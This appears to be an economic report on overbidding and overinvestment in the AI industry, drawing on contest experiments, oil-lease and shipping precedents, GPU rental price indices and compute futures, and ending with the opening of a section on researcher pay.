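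Players also overbid when spending more improves their odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments on Tullock's proportional contest and found significant overbidding in 28 of them. The median excess over the predicted bid was 72%. Sheremeta's broader survey with Emmanuel Dechenaux and Dan Kovenock also covers all-pay auctions, where people overbid too, and workplace-style tournaments, where average effort is close to the prediction.

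More rivals make the excess larger. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim and colleagues with two, four and nine players, and combining their results with Tullock's formula gives total spending as a share of the prize:

| Players | Predicted total | Excess over prediction | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the prize | 30% | 65% of the prize |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

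Chowdhury and Marini (2024) re-examine the same 30 experiments in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* and describe the same relationship with the number of rivals.

### Why players overbid, and what larger budgets change

Some of the excess bidding comes from confusion. Sheremeta had four players compete for a prize of 120, for which the best bid is 22.5, and varied only their budgets. Players bid 29.3 on average with a budget of 60 and 21.0 with a budget of 40. Both budgets allowed the best bid, so a careful player would have ignored the difference. A confused player who picks a number at random bids more on average when the range is wider. Being richer may also make people more willing to spend, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

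Others seem to enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of players still paid to win it, and those who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to bid more for real money. Some may have bid only because the experimenter asked them to. In another experiment, about two-thirds of players behaved as if they cared about both their own earnings and earning more than their rivals.

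Overbidding also costs the overbidder little. Suppose four players compete for $100. If each makes the best bid, $18.75, each expects a profit of $6.25. A player who doubles that bid still expects to make $2.50, only $3.75 less. But the expected profit of each of the three rivals drops from $6.25 to $1.25, a combined loss of $15. A lab that spends too much may therefore see little sign of the mistake in its own accounts, because its rivals bear most of the damage.

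Three of the surveyed results bear on AI companies more directly:

- Players bid closer to the prediction when each receives a share of the prize instead of a chance at all of it. AI labs share a market, so their excess may be smaller than the median.
- Players who earn their money before the contest bid less than players who receive it as a gift. This might make a hyperscaler that spends its own profits more careful than a start-up with a large new investment, although nobody has tested that on companies.
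- Pairs of players who can talk to each other usually agree to bid almost nothing. Competition law makes such an agreement risky for rival companies.

Whether people overbid depends on the form of the contest. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, also found overbidding in all-pay auctions, but found systematic underbidding in wars of attrition, where rivals keep paying until one gives up and the winner pays only as much as the loser did. Labs' long data-centre contracts resemble all-pay auctions, while their monthly research spending is more like a war of attrition, because a struggling lab has repeated chances to quit.

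These experiments show that people can overbid even when they know what the prize is worth. They don't show how large the excess would be in AI. A company has a board, lenders and finance staff to question its bids, and enough money is at stake to make them pay attention. But nobody at an AI lab knows what the prize is worth, so a lab could also make the mistake of misjudging it.

### The winner's curse and offshore oil

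Suppose an oil tract is worth $100 million, but no bidder knows this. Each company's geologists independently estimate $60 million, $100 million or $140 million with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to win. The highest estimate averages about $118 million with two bidders and about $135 million with five.

If every company bids 80% of its estimate, the winner pays about $94 million on average and makes money when there are two bidders, but pays about $108 million and loses money when there are five. To break even with five bidders, companies would have to bid no more than about 74% of their estimates. A sensible bidder therefore bids more cautiously as the number of rivals grows, even though this feels wrong to anyone who wants to win.

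Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described this effect in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little on their leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They pointed to how far apart competing bids were. At a 1969 sale of leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled about $900 million and the second-highest bids only about $370 million, so the winners could have paid far less. But a gap like this shows only that bidders disagreed, since a company that knew more than its rivals might also have bid far above them.

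In a 1988 paper, Ken Hendricks and Robert Porter studied federal offshore leases, sold between 1959 and 1969, on tracts next to ones where a company had already found oil or gas. The neighbouring company had drilling results that its rivals lacked, and it made substantial profits on the tracts it won. Other bidders roughly broke even on average, and they lost money on tracts where the neighbour had not bid. Their breaking even overall suggests that they understood their disadvantage and bid cautiously.

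In AI, cloud providers are the companies most like these neighbours. They see how quickly their customers' use of compute is growing, and some sell AI models themselves. An investor without that information should ask why a better-informed company passed up a deal. But a cloud provider's choice of deals can depend on its stake in a customer as well as on its forecast.

The winner's curse should be weaker for compute than for oil leases, because most bidders get some compute. If four of the five companies in the example above each won an identical tract, the winners' estimates would average about $109 million, compared with $135 million when only one company wins. Hiring is closer to the oil case, since only one lab can employ a given researcher, and it may be the lab that most overestimated what that person would contribute.

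### Companies that won takeover battles

Takeover contests involve experienced executives and very large sums. In *Winning by Losing*, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2012) studied American takeovers between 1985 and 2012 in which at least two listed companies bid for the same target. They focused on contests that lasted longer than the median, where the rivals seemed evenly matched. They used the losing bidder to estimate how the winner would have done without the deal. The two companies' share prices had moved closely together for three years before the contest, but over the three years after the merger, the winners' shares trailed the losers' by 24%.

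In their first draft, Malmendier and colleagues estimated that losing bidders outperformed winners by 50%, but the gap was 24% in the version published in 2018. In a sample from outside North America, it was 14%. The gap in the American data comes from contests before 2000. In later contests, winners outperformed losers by an estimated 14%, though this difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Short contests also show no significant gap, and in about a third of the long ones the winner did better than the loser.

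The premium that winners paid above the target's market value averaged only 10% of the winner's own market value, so even if all of it was wasted, it would explain less than half of a 24% gap. The winners' operating cash flow kept pace with the losers', but their net debt rose from about 12% to 20% of company value while the losers' stayed flat. The gap was larger in all-cash deals, though the difference between cash and other deals could be due to chance. Contests with three or more bidders turned out no worse than contests with two, although the winner's curse and the laboratory results would lead one to expect worse outcomes with more bidders.

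Comparing a winning bidder with a narrow loser helps separate the effect of winning from whatever affects both companies, such as an industry boom. An AI version would compare labs that won a large block of chips or a research team with labs that nearly won it. This would be difficult because there are few such pairs, several of the labs have no long record of share prices, and a lab that loses one block of chips can usually buy another.

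In the takeovers studied, the winning bidders' share prices on announcement day did not predict which mergers would do badly over three years. This suggests that a sudden market fall is also weak evidence that any particular AI purchase was a mistake. In October 2026, for example, a leading index of chipmakers' shares dropped 14% in a month, according to The Straits Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*.

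### What shipowners got wrong

Ships that carry coal, iron ore and grain resemble AI chips in that owners can lease them out and supply is slow to grow. A new ship takes 18 to 36 months to arrive, so daily lease rates can soar when trade picks up. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) used monthly data from 1976 to 2011 to calculate what an investor would have earned by buying a used ship, leasing it out and selling it later.

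The largest boom began in 2003, when Chinese construction pushed up demand for iron ore. In 2001, a five-year-old ship of a standard mid-sized type leased for $5,325 a day and sold for $14 million. By December 2007, such a ship leased for $61,000 a day and sold for $89 million. Owners rushed to order more, and ships on order rose from less than 10% of the existing fleet at the end of 2001 to more than 75% in August 2008. By 2011, lease rates and ship prices had almost returned to where they started. An investor who bought in December 2007 lost 76% in one year.

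Scarcity explains why ships leased at high rates, but the high prices of used ships are harder to explain. At December 2007 rates, a ship earned about $20 million a year more than in 2001, so the $75 million rise in its price equaled almost four years of the extra income. Historically, only about a fifth of an unusual gain in earnings was left a year later. Greenwood and Hanson estimated that buyers at the peaks may have paid more than twice what ships would have been worth to a buyer who expected such gains to fade at their usual speed.

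The pattern holds across the whole period. When earnings were one standard deviation above average, a fairly typical swing, returns over the next two years were about 17 percentage points lower. A one-standard-deviation rise in new orders went with returns about 11 points lower over the following year. High earnings and heavy investment each helped predict low returns even after accounting for the other, and leaving out the boom and bust of 2006 to 2010 did not remove the effect of earnings.

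To explain the pattern, Greenwood and Hanson built a model in which owners can overestimate how long high demand will last and underestimate how many ships their rivals will order. In the version that best fits the data, 68% of a jump in demand remains after one year and 46% after two, but owners act as if the figures were 80% and 64%. They also expect rivals to order about half as many ships as the rivals actually do.

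The errors reinforce each other. An owner who expects demand to stay strong will pay far too much for a used ship if they also fail to foresee the flood of new ones. If they do foresee it, they will not pay much, because lease rates will soon drop. Demand fades fairly slowly, but earnings collapse within a year or so because the new ships arrive.

These errors are inferences from prices and orders, since nobody asked the shipowners what they were thinking. Greenwood and Hanson doubt the alternative explanation that owners knew returns would be poor and accepted them because they felt unusually willing to take risks. The expected return over the next year, compared with safe government bonds, ranged from a gain of 16% to a loss of 43%, and it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly accept the loss. Ship earnings and prices also became more volatile after booms, which would normally lead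 investors to demand higher returns.

During the shipping boom that peaked in 1990, lease rates rose, but owners ordered few new ships, and rates fell only modestly in the recession that followed. This suggests that a shortage does not have to end in a crash if buyers show restraint.

### A test for rented chips

The equivalent calculation for an AI chip is simple. An owner's return over a year is

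(rent received − running costs + the chip's resale price at the end − its price at the start) ÷ its price at the start.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run, and rents for $2.50 an hour for 7,000 hours of the year. If the owner can resell it for $20,000 at the end of the year, they earn about 8%. If new capacity pushes the rent down to $1.50 and the resale price to $12,000, they lose about 42%.

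If buyers overbid, returns should be predictably low after periods of high rents and heavy orders. If returns after such periods are sometimes high and sometimes low, with no pattern, the buyers' forecasts were probably reasonable. A fall in rents would not prove overbidding, because well-informed buyers also expect rents to drop as new chips arrive. They would pay less for a chip, relative to its current rent, when a lot of capacity is on order.

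Analysts could run a quicker check before those returns are in by adding up the capacity that the hyperscalers, neoclouds and labs say they will build, and comparing the total with the rival capacity each company assumes in its own plans. Shipping companies are estimated to have assumed only half the true figure. Underestimating rivals is more dangerous when there are many builders. In the proportional contest, it has the same effect as the overconfidence described earlier, which made five labs spend far more than predicted but two labs slightly less.

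There are four important differences between ships and chips:

- Hundreds of firms owned ships, and none had more than a few per cent of the fleet. A handful of companies own most AI compute and announce their spending plans, so each can see more of what its rivals are doing. Seeing may not be enough, since laboratory players who watched their rivals bid first still overbid.
- A ship works for about 25 years, and a chip becomes outdated much sooner. A glut of chips should therefore clear faster, but an owner has less time to wait for a recovery.
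- One mid-sized cargo ship is much like another. A chip can lose value because a better chip has come out, even when there is no glut.
- Shipping grew slowly, with the fleet's capacity rising by about 5% a year between 1976 and 2011. AI compute has been growing many times faster. A buyer who expects more growth is not making the shipowners' error unless the growth slows sooner than the buyer thinks.

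The shipping study also covers 35 years and several booms. The AI boom has not yet gone through a full cycle, so for now the test can compare chip generations or regions but cannot establish a pattern.

### Railways, fibre and 3G licences

A buildup can cause many of its investors heavy losses and still benefit its customers. In the British railway boom of the 1840s, promoters commonly promised dividends of around 10%, but actual dividends were far lower, and railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The lines stayed open, though, and gave passengers and manufacturers cheaper transport for generations.

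Telecoms companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, laying far more optical fibre than internet traffic needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, both went bankrupt in 2002. Singapore's state-backed ST Telemedia then bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of what the network had cost to build. Later owners could profit at prices too low to cover the original builders' costs, and internet users got cheap capacity.

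In 2000, Britain raised about £22.5 billion and Germany about €50 billion by auctioning licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. The fees did not create any radio spectrum, so they were almost pure transfers from telecoms companies to governments, and the clearest gains went to taxpayers. Two of the six German winners never built a 3G network. Users did get 3G service, but not because the companies had paid so much.

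AI spending mixes these cases. Paying a researcher more to move between labs is most like paying a 3G licence fee. Data-centre buildings and grid connections are more like railways, because someone else can use them for decades if the first owner fails. Chips fit the railway comparison less well. Others could rent a bankrupt lab's chips cheaply, but only for a few years, whereas a railway that failed in 1850 was still carrying passengers in 1900.

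## What GPU rental prices show

For most of 2026, owners of AI chips raised rental prices, even on chips that Nvidia had launched four years earlier. If AI companies had already built more computing power than anyone wanted, owners would be cutting prices to attract customers. The size of the increases is harder to establish, because the same chip rents at several prices on the same day and each published index covers a different part of the market.

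### Three ways to rent the same chip

Most price data are for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The faster B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin, in 2026.

*Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), by the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists on-demand H100 prices from $1.38 an hour, at a small provider whose customers share the hardware, to $12.29 at Microsoft. Microsoft's price also covers fast networking, technical support and security certifications, so the ninefold gap partly reflects differences in service.

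The length of the rental matters too. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the market into three segments by length. Short rentals last less than three months. They include on-demand chips, which a customer can rent and return at will, and spot chips, which the provider can take back at any time. Much of this capacity is not under a longer contract.

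Contracts of three months to about three years make up the middle of the market. Start-ups and smaller labs sign many of them, typically paying a quarter of the rent in advance. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because ordinary companies compete there with large buyers who have run out of capacity elsewhere.

AI labs sign most of the four- and five-year contracts, which they use to secure clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that draw 50 or 100 megawatts. A neocloud can borrow against such a contract, and the lab takes on most of the risk that rents will fall. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease instead, because lenders trust its credit more than a lab's, and passes the compute on to the lab for a share of the income.

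Most spending on GPU rental goes through privately negotiated contracts. Public prices are mostly on-demand prices, which providers rarely change. Suppose a provider has 1,000 chips and charges $3 an hour for each. If customers rent 600 chips one month and 950 the next, demand has risen by more than half, but the price is still $3. The provider raises the price only when nearly every chip is rented, so a chart of on-demand prices has long flat stretches and sudden steps.

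Utilisation, the share of chips that customers are renting, is a quicker measure of demand. But it also cannot rise once every chip is rented, since a provider with 1,000 chips is full whether customers want 1,000 or 5,000. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip by March 2026, and that customers who had some kept it even after providers raised prices.

### Who publishes the prices

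SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month about one-year H100 contracts and publishes the range that contains the middle half of the prices. It also publishes an hourly composite. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the composite as a weighted average of prices from clouds and marketplaces, with hyperscalers counting for more. For the H100, the composite also includes the contract survey. The method rejects any price that jumps implausibly far, which keeps out errors but could also make the composite slow to reflect a real jump.

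Two start-ups, Silicon Data and Ornn, run competing indices. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Silicon Data combines data from about 100 sources every hour and does not act as a broker. Ornn also finds short-term capacity for start-ups, and investors were in talks to value it at up to about $1 billion.

Platts, which has priced oil and other commodities for more than a century, began publishing compute prices in December 2026. Its parent, S&P Global Energy, says Platts assesses prices for four Nvidia chips in the United States at 1:30 p.m. Central Time each day. Platts gets its data from neoclouds and plans to add prices for future delivery, according to Интерфакс's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*.

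| Index | What it measures | Publisher's other interests |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis survey | One-year H100 contracts, monthly | Sells research to investors and arranges some rentals |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Cloud and marketplace prices, hourly, plus the survey for the H100 | The same |
| Silicon Data | Rental prices from about 100 sources, hourly | Planned futures would use its index |
| Ornn | Settled rentals | Brokers capacity; planned futures would use its index |
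| Platts | On-demand and interruptible (spot) prices, daily | Sells price data; its prices come from sellers |

SemiAnalysis and Ornn both earn money from a busy rental market, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong. In September 2026, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argued that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keeps older chips useful for longer. The argument is plausible, but it also suits Ornn, which rents and prices those chips. The two companies' indices use different methods, so together they are more informative than either alone.

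### The stalled futures market

Current rental prices don't show what people with money at stake expect chips to earn in later years. A futures contract sets a price today for delivery at a later date, so if traders could buy an hour on an H100 for delivery in 2028, the price would reflect what they expect chips to earn by then.

The exchange operator CME Group planned to list futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 prices up to 36 months ahead, and Intercontinental Exchange planned contracts on Ornn's index. CME hoped to start on 5 October 2026, but The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would not approve the contracts in time. The CFTC has since extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading cannot begin before early 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨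 交易所受挫*.

The status of Kalshi, a prediction market, is less clear. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported CME's complaint that Kalshi already offered a similar product while the regulator was still reviewing CME's. The later report lists Kalshi among the companies that have only announced plans.

The CFTC worries that traders could manipulate prices in an opaque market with few suppliers. A trader holding futures on 10 million GPU-hours would gain $1 million for every 10-cent rise in the index. Overpaying by $1 an hour for 100,000 hours of real rentals would cost only $100,000, and in a thin market that might be enough to raise the index by 10 cents.

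Compute is also hard to standardise. An H100-hour is not interchangeable with a B200-hour, so CME had to design separate contracts, as البيان's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* explains. Traders tried to trade internet bandwidth as a commodity in 1999, but its quality varied too much for them to agree on a benchmark, and the effort collapsed along with its sponsor, Enron.

### The H100's fall and recovery

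H100 rents reached $8 an hour in early 2024 and fell below $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan, a drop of more than 75%. Contract prices fell less because contract customers had never paid $8. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts fell 44%, from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025.

| Period | One-year contract range | Midpoint | SemiAnalysis composite |
|---|---|---|---|
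| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | none |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | none |

SemiAnalysis reported the rise from $1.70 to $2.35 in March 2026 as "almost 40%". It returned one-year rental prices to their spring 2024 level, still well below 2023. The composite barely moved over the same months and so did not reflect the shortage, probably because it depends heavily on clouds that had sold out without changing their prices.

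Later readings come from other indices and mostly describe shorter rentals. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53. The completed-rental index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it was about $2.62 in mid-September, far below Ornn's figure from nine days earlier. Ornn's price had ranged from the mid-$2s to above $3 within a month, so a sudden fall could explain the gap, or the two indices may count different rentals.

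Renewals give a cleaner comparison, because the chip and the customer stay the same. In November 2025, *Charts of the Week*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reported that CoreWeave's customers were renewing H100 contracts at only 5% below the original price. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis had heard of renewals at the rates customers had agreed to two or three years earlier. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that some customers had renewed multiyear Hopper rentals at up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Kress's figure is a maximum and comes from the company that sells the chips, but together the three reports suggest that renewal prices rose relative to the original rates.

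### Where the figures disagree

In the first quarter of 2026, Ornn's H100 and B200 prices fell to about 23% below their January levels while one-year contracts got more expensive. Both movements can be real, because a one-year rent should roughly equal the average short-term rent that people expect over the year. If short rentals cost $1.80 now and buyers expect them to cost $2.55 after three months, a one-year contract is worth about $2.36. Ornn's index also records only rentals that take place, so providers with nothing left to rent drop out of it. The remaining prices may come from small or badly connected clusters that nobody wanted under contract.

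Later prices favour the first explanation. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who follows Ornn's data, found that the B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. The contract market had moved first. The rise also supports SemiAnalysis's survey, which a sceptic could have dismissed in March as the optimism of a firm that arranges rentals.

Two reports also disagree about figures that a16z published in October 2026 from Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable reported that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gave 143%, 111% and 54%, plus 9% for the older A100. Asianet Newsable also reported that rents were 9% to 143% higher than straight-line depreciation over six years would imply. Those are the lowest and highest figures in the other report, which seems to have presented this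 gap as the rise since January.

The H100 figures are consistent with each other. By mid-October the path would have dropped about 13%, so a rent that had risen 35% would be about 55% above it. A 160% rise in the H200 rent would put it about 200% above the path, which doesn't match the reported figure, so at least one H200 figure must use a different date or starting point. The safest reading is that H100 rents rose by about a third and that H200 and B200 rents more than doubled. Ornn's B200 prices are consistent with this. The low of $2.31 was about 23% below the January price, which implies a January price near $3, and by 7 September the price was $6.75. Andreessen Horowitz was publicising data from a company it had invested in, as its crypto fund had led Ornn's first funding round.

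### What a rented chip earns

An H100 rented 90% of the time at $2.35 an hour earns $2.35 × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about $18,500 a year. IntuitionLabs puts an eight-chip H100 server at $300,000 to $460,000, so $48,000 per chip is a reasonable middle figure. If electricity, space and staff cost $5,000 a year, the owner keeps about $13,500 and recovers the purchase price in roughly three and a half years. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, recovering the price would take 5.7 years.

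Companies spread a chip's cost over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A $48,000 chip adds $8,000 a year to a company's expenses if the company expects it to last six years, and $16,000 if it expects three. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overestimating how long their chips would last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

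SemiAnalysis's price history allows a rough test. Suppose an owner bought an H100 for $48,000 in mid-2023 and leased it out 90% of the time on one-year contracts at the midpoint price.

| Lease signed | Rent per hour | Income after $5,000 of running costs | Cost still to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | $2.98 | $18,500 | $29,500 |
| Mid-2024 | $2.30 | $13,100 | $16,400 |
| Mid-2025 | $1.85 | $9,600 | $6,800 |
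| Mid-2026 (at April's price) | $2.40 | $13,900 | none; $7,100 ahead |

If the chip had been worthless after three years, the owner would have lost $6,800. But it kept earning, and the purchase would pay for itself around the end of 2026. The A100 is better evidence on how chips hold their value with age, because Nvidia began shipping it in 2020. IntuitionLabs found specialist clouds still renting A100s for $1.10 to $1.50 an hour in 2026. Nvidia replied to Burry that six-year-old A100s were still running at full utilisation, as Blockworks' *Friday charts* reported. Full utilisation doesn't show that owners recovered the purchase price, because they will keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds its running costs.

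Comparing rents with a straight depreciation path, as a16z did, is also too lenient a test. A chip's book value represents everything it has yet to earn, while its rent is only what it earns now. If the rent fell steadily to zero over six years, after three years it would be half its starting level, but only a quarter of the chip's total earnings would remain. Straight-line depreciation fits a chip whose rent stays roughly level, but in October 2025 H100 contract rents were 44% below their early 2023 level, so Burry had a reasonable case on the evidence at the time. His case was much weaker by April 2026, when rents were only 21% below that level.

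The accounting test is whether the chip can earn back its remaining book value. After three of its six years, the $48,000 chip still has a book value of $24,000. To recover that in three more years, the owner needs $8,000 a year after running costs, which takes an average rent of about $1.65. With 10% interest on the money still tied up, the rent needed is about $1.80. The April price of $2.40 is above both figures, while the October 2025 low is above only the $1.65. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, reached a similar judgement from his own data. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, he calculated that AI spending "just about clears the depreciation hurdle", but warned that margins were thin and that his figures excluded financing costs.

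Resale prices are more mixed. Barkr's (2026) like-for-like index of used chips reached a record 118 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. IntuitionLabs reports used H100s selling for $6,000 to $22,000, compared with $40,000 in late 2023. These can both be true because Barkr's index starts after much of the fall from the 2023 peak. At $14,000, a used H100 that brought in $13,500 a year would pay for itself in about a year, excluding the cost of the server. Either used chips are hard to put to use, or their buyers doubt that today's rents will last.

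The H100 is also only one chip, and most of the depreciation Burry was worried about will be on Blackwell and Rubin chips, which cost more and are still new.

### Why rents rose

Customers used more compute. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter, and attributes much of the demand for chips to AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models. Tunguz (2026) reported in April that the shortage was causing outages at Anthropic and forcing OpenAI to cancel products. Outages are hard to explain by hoarding, because they occur when the chips that serve customers are already busy. However, a lab can also leave too few chips for customers by reserving others for training.

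Tunguz also noticed that jumps in the B200's price followed or coincided with every major model release since September 2025. This is weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps. Labs release models so often that almost any jump will come soon after a release, and labs' demand for chips rises before a release, while they train and test the model.

Memory costs rose as well. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. This raised the cost of new servers but not of running existing H100s, whose memory was already installed. Server makers added more to their prices than the memory had cost them, and some operators then delayed or abandoned planned data centres. That left customers competing for the chips already in service.

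Rents for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation chip, rose about 65% between January and October. Nvidia's American list price for the chip rose 21%, from $13,250 earlier in 2026 to $16,000, according to The New Indian Express. Passing on the higher cost of new hardware should have raised rents by no more than 21%, so something else accounts for most of the increase.

Late deliveries cause part of the shortage. SemiAnalysis found in March that new Blackwell orders would not arrive until June or July and that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Buyers who expect a shortage also make it worse. Renters refused to release on-demand chips, some sublet parts of their clusters, AI labs renewed their old H100 leases instead of letting the chips return to the market, and neoclouds rushed to buy servers before prices rose again. Kress said in November that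 cloud companies were using all their Nvidia chips, but a cloud company counts a chip as used when someone has rented it, even if the renter leaves it idle. Rents and provider utilisation therefore don't show whether renters are using chips or hoarding them.

GPU rental prices also don't show whether labs are paying with revenue or with investors' money. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer labs among the reasons that demand rose. A lab that spends $100 million on chips pushes up rents by the same amount whether the money comes from investors or customers. SemiAnalysis considers the question of value settled, claiming that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, but it bases this largely on its own use of them. Its staff write software and analyse data all day, which makes it close to an ideal customer, and the marginal buyer may get much less value.

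The evidence for growing use is strong, since data-centre chips were selling in record numbers while rents climbed. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. Delays and hoarding probably explain why rents moved so suddenly. Ornn's H200 price jumped in late May, then fell by about a quarter before climbing again, and customers' underlying need for compute is unlikely to have changed that quickly in both directions.

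### The same chip at almost five times the price

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so comparing prices there with prices elsewhere works roughly like an experiment in limiting supply. A server with B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market in late 2026, while in China it reportedly sold in October for 18.5 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to a Financial Times report relayed in IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. The Financial Times also reported, according to IntuitionLabs, that black-market prices for restricted Nvidia chips in China more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

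The hardware does the same work in Shanghai as in Texas. A Chinese buyer pays 4.6 times as much because few such servers are available, and because the price has to cover the smugglers' costs and the risk of getting caught. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.4, as in the earlier example of inelastic supply, and stays the same at every price, cutting the supply by a little under half would multiply the price by 4.6, even if buyers found AI no more useful than before.

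Restrictions can also lower rents elsewhere. New American rules on shipping AI chips to certain countries have contributed to spare capacity in some Asian markets, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51% of the services in future contracts must go to customers outside China, which would free more capacity. When governments decide who may use a chip, its price in any one country is a poor measure of what AI is worth there.

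### Chips that arrive in 2027

Rents in late 2026 are good evidence that the industry did not yet have too many chips. But a company that orders Rubin chips for 2027 will depend on rents until the early 2030s. High rents also attract new supply that arrives later, as they did in shipping. SpaceX alone expects to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026 and to add about 10 more in 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

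SpaceX also made the first large price cut. In November 2026 it lowered short-term Blackwell rents for small customers from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to a SemiAnalysis note described in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. The new price was still well above the $6.75 that Ornn had recorded for the B200 in September. Analysts at New Street Research do not consider the cut a collapse, because it brought small customers close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. Elon Musk replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for the large ones that labs use for training, and that SpaceX's average rent was going up. He was looking for tenants at the time, and no public index covers large clusters separately.

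SpaceX was also reportedly offering to rent out about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic might not keep, at about $5 an hour each for early 2027, when Ornn's current price was $6.53. This is the nearest thing to a public price for future compute, and it is 23% below the current price, though a customer renting 50,000 chips would expect a discount anyway.

Rents for older chips are especially likely to fall when new ones become plentiful, because customers care about the total cost of the work rather than the hourly rate. IntuitionLabs estimates that an H100 does three to five times as much work per hour as an A100 on the kind of model behind today's chatbots. If it does four times as much and rents for $3 an hour, a customer who can get either should pay no more than 75 cents an hour for the A100. Specialist clouds were charging $1.10 to $1.50 an hour for A100s in 2026, partly because H100s were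 expensive or unavailable. A large supply of Rubin chips would put the same pressure on Hopper and Blackwell rents.

High rents are also poor evidence of whether the labs make money, since the rent that SpaceX earns is a cost to Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and it can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027. Labs bill customers by the token, a unit of text, and Kress reported that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. If a lab's rent per chip doubled while its price per token fell by 60%, it would have to sell five times as many tokens per chip-hour to cover the same share of its rent.

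## What researcher pay shows

Researchers have no list prices, so outsiders estimate their pay from company accounts, visa records, pay surveys and press reports. The figures range from about $245,000 a year to more than $1 billion for a single package. Much of that range exists because the sources count different things.

### From company accounts to press reports

Company accounts are the most reliable source, because auditors check the annual figures and the company is liable for errors. The largest item is usually stock-based compensation, meaning pay in shares or share options, which companies record as a cost at an estimated value. Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of it in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. (Half-year and quarterly figures usually get a lighter check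 than annual ones.)

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its staff, about $1.1 billion of it in shares, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. With 5,300 employees, that is about $107,000 a month each, or $38,000 without the shares. Both figures include benefits and payroll taxes, and they are averages for all staff, not only researchers.

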